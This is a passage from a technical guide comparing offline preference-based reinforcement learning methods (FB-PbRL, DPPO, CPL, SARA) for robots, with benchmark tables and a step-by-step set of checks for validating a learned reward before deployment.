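and the policy chooses the action with the highest value. Suppose a maze has two rooms, with B = (1, 0) in the left one and (0, 1) in the right one. Heading left has F = (8, 2) and heading right has F = (3, 7), and for simplicity F doesn't change with z. If the task vector is (0, 1), which stands for a reward in the right room, the values are 2 and 7, so the agent heads right. If it is (1, 0), they are 8 and 3, and the agent heads left. Training covers many values of z in advance, so a new task requires only a new vector.

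### Searching for the task vector

FB-PbRL finds z from the comparisons. Let b_A and b_B be the averages of B over the steps of segments A and B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−z · (b_A − b_B))).

With B fixed, this is logistic regression with 50 or 100 unknowns. The loss is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, whereas a reward network has many thousands of weights and no such guarantee. The published algorithm also rescales z to a fixed length after each step to stop it from growing without limit. Minimising a convex loss over vectors of fixed length is not a convex problem, however, so the guarantee doesn't strictly carry over.

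Yang, Hsu and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model with average rewards in place of sums. In their formula, z · B(s) is a reward for each state, although they say that their method needs no reward model. The method restricts this reward to combinations of features that matter for predicting future states. In their experiments B depends only on the state, so the reward can't penalise torque directly.

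The search alone often isn't enough, because the networks were trained on random tasks and may poorly represent the task people want. The full method therefore keeps training F, B and the policy around the current z, and uses the comparisons to adjust B as well as to select the task vector z.

The main experiments used 2000 scripted comparisons of 200-step segments. The table gives average returns over four tasks in each setting. OPRL is Shin and colleagues' method, which chooses its own comparisons.

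| Setting | DPPO | OPPO | OPRL | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 251 | 276 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 247 | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 309 | 569 | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| PointMass | 16 | 24 | 337 | 69 | 571 |

DPPO and OPPO had little good behaviour to copy here, and their low scores support the explanation of CPL's result on the walker replay data. The features can't make up for a lack of relevant data. In PointMass, a maze with four rooms, the full method scored 927 when the goal was in the top-left room, where the exploring agent started, but 6 when the goal was in the bottom-right room, which the recordings rarely cover.

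Most of the improvement on Cheetah and Walker comes from the features. Yang, Hsu and colleagues tried the same features with a conventional reward network fitted to the comparisons, and this version averaged 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped. On Cheetah and Walker, it achieved about two thirds or more of the full method's improvement over OPRL.

### Fewer labels and more noise

The tests with fewer labels used comparisons drawn from 400 segments of only 25 steps. Reducing the number of comparisons from 2000 to 200 lowered the average return on Quadruped by about 10 percent. Performance on Walker also declined gradually. Below 500 comparisons, it fell behind the best competing method that learns features in advance, but by no more than 10 percent. This is a strong result because the competing method used the true rewards of 10,000 transitions.

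In a separate test on Quadruped, FB-PbRL still beat every baseline at a noise ratio of 20 percent. As the ratio approached 50 percent, all methods did worse and FB-PbRL's lead over DPPO shrank. Because this noise turns some clear answers into ties, a ratio of 50 percent is equivalent to flipping only about 37.5 percent of the clear answers, so the labels still contain some information.

FB-PbRL's high scores on the two pen datasets with human labels are harder to attribute to the comparisons. The pre-trained networks had performed poorly with the hand, so the researchers added an imitation term and extra encoders for these two datasets. The imitation term makes it more likely that the scores come from the demonstrations. On a button-pressing task with 200 human comparisons, FB-PbRL succeeded 71 percent of the time, DPPO 50 percent, and Choi and colleagues' method, which trains an explicit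 reward from ranked lists, 70 percent.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Labels in the main tests | Effect of wrong labels | How it can improve on the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | 100 to 500 human | average falls from 70 to 55 with 20% flipped | by copying the better segments |
| CPL | 100 to 500 human, 10,000 scripted | – | by copying the better segments |
| SARA | 100 to 500 human | average unchanged with 20% flipped, down 7 points with 40% | through IQL |
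| FB-PbRL | 100 to 200 human, 200 to 2000 scripted | still ahead of its baselines at a noise ratio of 20% | through values learned in advance for many tasks |

No experiment compares SARA with FB-PbRL. Their noise tests use different labels and recordings, and their percentages mean different things. SARA has the better evidence for a team with recordings of competent behaviour but doubtful labels. FB-PbRL suits a team with a large, varied set of recordings and few labels, particularly if it wants to train the same robot on several tasks. Its pre-training takes about 20 hours but is needed only once per robot. DPPO and CPL are reasonable choices when the recordings already contain long stretches of good behaviour.

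The published scores also depend on resources that an offline team wouldn't have. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, like Rajaram and colleagues, test the policy repeatedly during training and report results from the point where its average performance was best. They do this for all methods, but finding that point requires a simulator and the environment reward.

### The case for keeping an explicit reward

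A team can examine an explicit reward before any robot moves. To find out why an agent stands still, for instance, the team starts by checking the rewards of recorded clips. DPPO produces only a policy and a segment predictor, so a bad action is harder to trace to a particular feature. SARA's similarity scores and FB-PbRL's z · B(s) can still be checked in this way.

A team can also reuse a learned reward when it switches from IQL to another algorithm, changes the amount of pessimism or adds new recordings, whereas with DPPO and CPL it has to retrain the policy on comparisons. Rajaram and colleagues also transferred a reward from one robot to another. They trained SARA on comparisons of the one-legged hopper, duplicated the leg's measurements to match the two-legged walker, and used the result to label walker2d-medium-replay. The policy scored only a few points lower than with the walker's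 own comparisons. In another experiment, they added SARA's reward to a known reward for moving an arm to a target. The arm then took the counter-clockwise route that the labels favoured, even though the clockwise route was shorter and the preferred examples didn't include that target.

Even if people do judge by regret, the two-stage approach can still be used. A network fitted to their answers approximates the advantage instead of the reward, and Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues prove that using the true advantage as a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The argument for CPL is then that it is simpler and avoids errors in value estimates. On replay data, where a good policy has to combine parts of many trajectories, the benefits of estimating values have so far outweighed the risk of error.

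## Tests to run before trusting the reward or the policy

A team with an explicit reward can run many checks before any robot moves. The quickest checks come first below, so the team can reject a bad reward before spending hours training a policy on it.

| Step | Test | Environment reward needed | Live trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Held-out accuracy | no | no |
| 2 | Probe trajectories | no | no |
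| 3 | Gradient saliency | no | no |
| 4 | Reward distance | yes, or a second learned reward | no |
| 5 | Shuffled labels | no, if people judge the policies | only to score the policies |
| 6 | Ensemble disagreement | no | no |
| 7 | Distance from labelled behaviour | no | yes, or a simulator |
| 8 | Fresh comparisons | no | yes |

### Held-out accuracy

The team sets some comparisons aside, fits the reward network to the rest and counts how many of the held-out answers it predicts correctly. This exposes a network that has learned nothing or has only memorised its training pairs. With few labels, the accuracy estimate is too imprecise to show much else. If the network gets 16 of 20 answers right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 58 to 92 percent, so it could be barely better than guessing or very good. With 80 of 100 right, the interval is 71 to 87 percent,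 and with 400 of 500 right, it is 76 to 83 percent.

Cross-validation lets a team test on every comparison in a small dataset. For example, the team splits 100 comparisons into five groups of 20 and trains five networks, each on four groups, and tests each network on the remaining group. The confidence interval for accuracy is then close to the one for 100 held-out comparisons.

These intervals assume that the comparisons are independent. Tien and colleagues tested each reward on 1,770 pairs, which would give a margin of error below one point for Reacher if the pairs were independent. But the pairs came from only 60 trajectories, so the real uncertainty is larger. Splitting the data by trajectory is also safer than splitting it by pair, which can put clips of the same trajectory in both the training set and the test set.

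Label noise lowers the best score a reward can be expected to reach. If the labeller flips 20 percent of answers, even a perfect reward will match only about 80 percent of the labels on clear comparisons, or about 16 out of 20.

A high test score doesn't show how well a reward works outside the recorded data. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that optimising a reward necessarily shifts the data away from the distribution it was tested on. In a simulated moon landing, a reward that Tien and colleagues fitted to 7,140 comparisons correctly predicted the preference in 94 percent of test pairs, but the policy trained on it had an average return of −6,272, compared with 179 for a policy trained on the environment reward. Higher accuracy doesn't reliably mean a better reward either. In Tien and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, rewards with a validation accuracy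 of 99.5 percent led to worse behaviour than rewards with 98.5 percent.

### Probe trajectories

The team picks a few recordings whose order is obvious, such as a good run, a robot standing idle and a robot that falls, and adds up the learned reward over each. Since comparisons of equal-length segments leave a constant undetermined, it should repeat the sums for a range of constants. Suppose the totals are as follows:

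| Trajectory | Steps | Total, no constant | Total, −0.25 per step | Total, −0.4 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good run | 1000 | 300 | 50 | −100 |
| Idle | 1000 | 100 | −150 | −300 |
| Fall | 60 | −12 | −27 | −36 |

Two trajectories with totals R₁ and R₂ and lengths T₁ and T₂ tie when the constant is (R₁ − R₂) / (T₂ − T₁). The good run therefore beats the fall when the constant is above −0.33, and idling beats the fall only when it is above −0.12. These thresholds depend on discounting, so the team should compute them with the discount factor used in policy training. With a factor of 0.99, the first threshold is about −0.71.

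The reward also has to rank the bad outcomes correctly. With a constant of −0.25, the good run still scores highest, but a policy that can't manage a good run would score higher by falling than by standing. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a general example. If a user ranks three states A, B, C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent goes to A and seems to work. When it can't reach A, it goes to C, the state the user ranked last.

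Probes only test behaviour that somebody thought to include. The reward for the spinning arm scored a folded arm below a successful reach, so it would have passed a probe that compared those two recordings.

### Gradient saliency

Saliency analysis helps find the inputs that drive the reward, as it did for the spinning arm. Tien and colleagues run a trajectory through the reward network, hold the weights fixed and backpropagate from the output to the inputs. The resulting gradients show how sensitive the predicted reward is to each input at each step.

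An input with a small gradient can still matter if it varies widely, as joint speed did for the spinning arm, so the team also records each input's range over the trajectory. A trajectory from the trained policy is therefore more revealing than a recorded one, if the team can collect it safely.

The sign of a reward gradient is often easier to judge than its size. In the feeding task, the reward's gradient with respect to the signed distance between spoon and mouth should change sign once the spoon passes the mouth, but the gradient Tien and colleagues plotted hardly changed.

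This test works best when a person knows how each input should affect the reward. A hopper's reward should rise with forward speed, but nobody can say in advance whether it should rise with knee angle. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, the paper from which Tien and colleagues took the method, warns that the method may miss problems and give engineers a false sense of security.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

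On a benchmark, researchers can compare the learned reward with the environment reward directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values greatly without changing which policy is best. *Potential shaping* also changes the rewards but not the best policy. It assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where γ is the discount factor. After discounting, the amount added when the agent enters a state cancels the amount subtracted when it leaves.

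Gleave and colleagues designed a distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), that ignores both changes. It takes four steps:

1. Choose the transitions on which to compare the two rewards, and the states and actions to use for the averages in step 2.
2. Remove any shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + γ × mean R(s′, A, S′) − mean R(s, A, S′) − γ × mean R(S, A, S′). Capital letters stand for independent random draws from the chosen states and actions.
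3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards over the chosen transitions.
4. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

In a small example, an agent moves in a corridor with two cells, left and right, and γ is 0.5. The environment reward gives 1 for every step that ends in the right cell. A shaped version adds shaping based on a potential of 2 for the right cell. A third, incorrect reward gives 1 for every change of cell, so the agent would walk back and forth forever.

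| Step | Environment | Shaped | Movement | Environment and shaped, adjusted | Movement, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left to left | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| left to right | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| right to left | 0 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| right to right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

For the shaped reward, steps from the left cell average 1, steps from the right cell average −1, and all steps average 0. The adjusted reward for moving from left to right is therefore 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5, the same as for the environment reward. The distance between the shaped reward and the environment reward is 0. If all four steps are equally common, the distance between the environment reward and the movement reward is 0.71.

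That last figure depends on the choice of transitions. The movement reward's distance is 0 if the comparison in step 3 uses only transitions that start in the left cell, and 1 if it uses only those that start in the right cell.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward to exploit this weakness. In a maze, their Mirage reward matched the environment reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it paid more than the goal did. These are the EPIC distances from the environment reward, with the average environment return of policies trained on each reward:

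| Reward | Random actions | Expert behaviour | Mixture of both | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The problem with the Mirage reward showed up only on the mixture, which got past the wall and then strayed from the goal. The same dependence on the data used for the comparison explains why Tien and colleagues' noisy labels gave a reward closer to the environment reward on the recordings but further from it on the policy's states. EPIC did better on the feeding task with hidden food, where the distance on the recordings was 0.68, compared with 0.17 when the reward network had information about the food.

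EPIC also ignores a constant added to the reward at every step, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes. This is correct for a task that never ends, as Gleave and colleagues assume. But if a hopper can fall and end the trajectory, the constant could determine whether standing or toppling is the best policy, even though the EPIC distance stays at 0.

The averages in step 2 also pair each state with next states from anywhere in the data, so a network that takes the next state as an input must assign rewards to impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across the room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposes DARD, which draws next states from a model of the environment instead. On Reacher, a reward fitted to comparisons led to a return of 33, and one fitted directly to numerical rewards led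 to 82. EPIC put the worse reward closer to the environment reward (a distance of 0.165, against 0.182 for the better one, using random actions). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one.

DARD is less suitable when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the reward network then dominate the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues mention robots with short time steps and smooth rewards, and the hopper fits that description well. Many reward networks fitted to preference comparisons take only a state and an action as input, so EPIC never evaluates them on impossible jumps between states.

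A small distance only loosely limits the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that this loss is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the distance, where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the rewards and K grows when good policies visit transitions that are rare in the chosen data. With γ = 0.99 and K and ‖R‖ both equal to 1, a distance of 0.05 allows a loss of 80, while a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100. Skalse and colleagues argue that this bound also measures loss in the wrong way. Their family of distances, STARC, uses the environment's dynamics and bounds the worst-case loss from both above and below.

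Without an environment reward, a team can still split its comparisons in half, fit a reward to each half, and measure the distance between the two rewards. A large distance means that the comparisons don't determine the reward. A small one is encouraging, though both halves may share a misleading feature.

### Shuffled labels

A shuffled-label control keeps the preference pairs but shuffles the labels among them. The team then refits the reward and retrains the policy with the same settings. If the new policy performs as well as the original, the labels contributed nothing, and the original policy's performance came from the offline data and the algorithm's pessimism.

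Training the reward network on shuffled labels matches the real procedure more closely than using a trivial reward, because the network still produces smooth, varied rewards that are normalised in the same way. Shuffled labels can also do more harm than a constant reward, as they did with the medium recordings in Venkataraman and colleagues' drawer experiment.

If a dataset stores the preferred segment first in every pair, shuffling the labels changes nothing, so the team has to swap the segments in randomly chosen pairs instead.

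The result of a single shuffle can be due to luck, so it is better to run several. If the real labels carried no information, they would still have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 shuffles. Rajaram and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours to train a policy with IQL on one GPU, so 19 shuffles would take nearly three days.

Scoring the two policies requires live trials or a simulator, but the team can first compare the actions they choose in recorded states. If the actions are almost identical, the labels made little difference. If the actions differ, the comparison doesn't show which policy is better, and the labels may still have taught the network the wrong thing.

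### Ensemble disagreement where the policy goes

A policy may favour transitions unlike any that people compared. To check for this, the team fits about five reward networks, each to a random resample of the comparisons, and normalises each network's rewards over the recordings. Without normalisation, two networks whose rewards differ only in scale or by a constant would seem to disagree.

The team then uses each network to score the policy's actions and the recorded actions in the same recorded states, and subtracts the recorded actions' average reward from the policy's. Suppose the five differences are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3. All five networks fit the comparisons, but two give the policy's actions a lower average reward than the recorded ones, so the comparisons aren't enough to tell whether the policy is an improvement.

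An experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows why relying on a single reward network is risky. In a small two-room world, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room, so comparisons rarely covered the outer one. Single networks sometimes gave the outer room a high reward by accident, and some new policies trained on them earned almost nothing. Every new policy trained on the average of five networks did at least as well as the agent that had collected the data.

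Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. If every preferred segment in the data is also a fast one, all five networks may reward speed.

### Distance from labelled behaviour

With a simulator or a few safe trials, the team can measure how far the policy has moved from the behaviour that people compared. Tien and colleagues took 50 trajectories from the reward's training data and 50 from the policy, and trained a classifier to tell their states and actions apart. The classifier's log-odds estimate how much more common a state and action is in one set than in the other. They can be used to estimate the symmetric *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The estimate is the average log-odds in favour of the policy over the policy's trajectories, plus the average log-odds in favour of the training data over the training trajectories.

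For the feeding robot, the divergence was 4.7 when the reward network received information about the food and 45.7 when it didn't. In the scratching task, the divergence fell from 15.6 to 8.6 when the researchers added the input that marks a successful scratch. But on Reacher with 52,326 comparisons, the divergence was slightly lower with noisy labels (6.7) than with perfect ones (7.4), even though noise generally led to worse policies.

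The divergence has no natural threshold, so the team needs a baseline, such as the divergence between two halves of the labelled data. A large divergence isn't always bad, because if most of the recordings show clumsy movement, a good policy should look different from them.

### Two checks that can mislead

*Off-policy evaluation* uses recorded data to estimate the return a policy would earn, without running it. One version weights each recorded trajectory by the product, over its steps, of the ratios between the new policy's and the old policy's action probabilities. If each ratio is 1.1, a 100-step trajectory gets a weight of nearly 14,000, so a few trajectories can dominate the estimate. Other versions fit a value function.

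Better estimates would not help to find an error in the learned reward. The policy's true return can be written as

true return = return under the learned reward + expected total of (environment reward − learned reward).

Off-policy evaluation with the learned reward estimates only a policy's return under that reward. If the learned reward is too high for spinning, the spinning policy will rank first even when the estimate is perfect. The method is still useful for finding errors in policy training, for instance when the value network predicts a much higher learned return than a separate estimate does.

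Researchers who save the policy many times during training and report the checkpoint with the highest environment return are using the reward that the experiment was supposed to hide. Choosing this way can also overstate the policy's performance. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has a random error of 5 points. The highest-scoring one will appear about 9 points better than it is. If the researchers average eight runs before picking a checkpoint, the inflation falls to about 3 points.

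Rajaram and colleagues use this second approach, averaging each score over the last eight evaluations to reduce the noise further, and say that some earlier reporting inflates results. Reporting the peak can also hide a policy that improves at first and then gets worse as it exploits errors in the learned reward. Li and colleagues avoid this part of the problem by scoring the final policy. A team without a simulator should likewise set the length of training in advance.

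### Fresh comparisons on the policy's own behaviour

If trials are safe, the strongest check is to run the policy a few times, pair its clips with good recorded ones and ask people which they prefer. This tests the reward on behaviour the policy produces, which the original comparisons may not have covered. People judge the clips directly, so the check needs no environment reward.

Ten pairs can be enough to reveal a serious failure. If people were indifferent, a split of 9 to 1 or more in either direction would occur only about 2 percent of the time. The team then compares the answers with the learned reward. If people prefer the recordings but the learned reward scores the policy higher, the reward is wrong. If the learned reward also scores the recordings higher, policy training has failed to find behaviour that scores better than the policy's own.

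A good test result applies only to the policy and conditions tested. Gleave and colleagues tested a reward learned from demonstrations in a maze. The policy trained alongside the reward had a return of −5.4, close to the −5.2 of policies trained on the environment reward, but new policies trained on the finished reward averaged −27.3. A team that wants to reuse a reward with another algorithm or robot therefore has to test the new policy too.

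On a real robot, the first trials should be short and slow, with a person ready to stop them. If that is too dangerous, people can judge clips from a learned model of the environment, as in Sim-OPRL, provided the model is accurate enough.

### Matching symptoms to causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy near 50 percent | too few labels, heavy noise, or inputs that omit what people judge | repeat some questions to measure the flip rate |
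| High accuracy, bad policy, and the learned reward prefers the policy to good recordings | a wrong feature | saliency and input ranges on the policy's trajectories |
| Bad policy, but the learned reward prefers good recordings | failed policy training or missing coverage | off-policy evaluation with the learned reward, then another algorithm |
| Good policy, equally good with shuffled labels | biased recordings | a run with zero reward, then a dataset that needs a reward |
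| The robot stands still, and standing has a lower reward per step but a higher total | the undetermined constant | probe totals over a range of constants |
| The robot stands still, and all probes have similar rewards per step | a flat reward combined with pessimism | a run with zero reward, then one with weaker pessimism |
| The robot soon falls or ends the task | a constant that is too low | probe totals for short and long trajectories |
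| The robot spins or moves at extreme speed | a small weight on an input with a wide range | distance from labelled behaviour, then saliency |
| Results vary widely when the team refits the reward | a reward that the comparisons leave undetermined | ensemble disagreement on the policy's actions |
| Behaviour gets worse late in training | exploitation of errors in the reward | fresh comparisons between early and late checkpoints |
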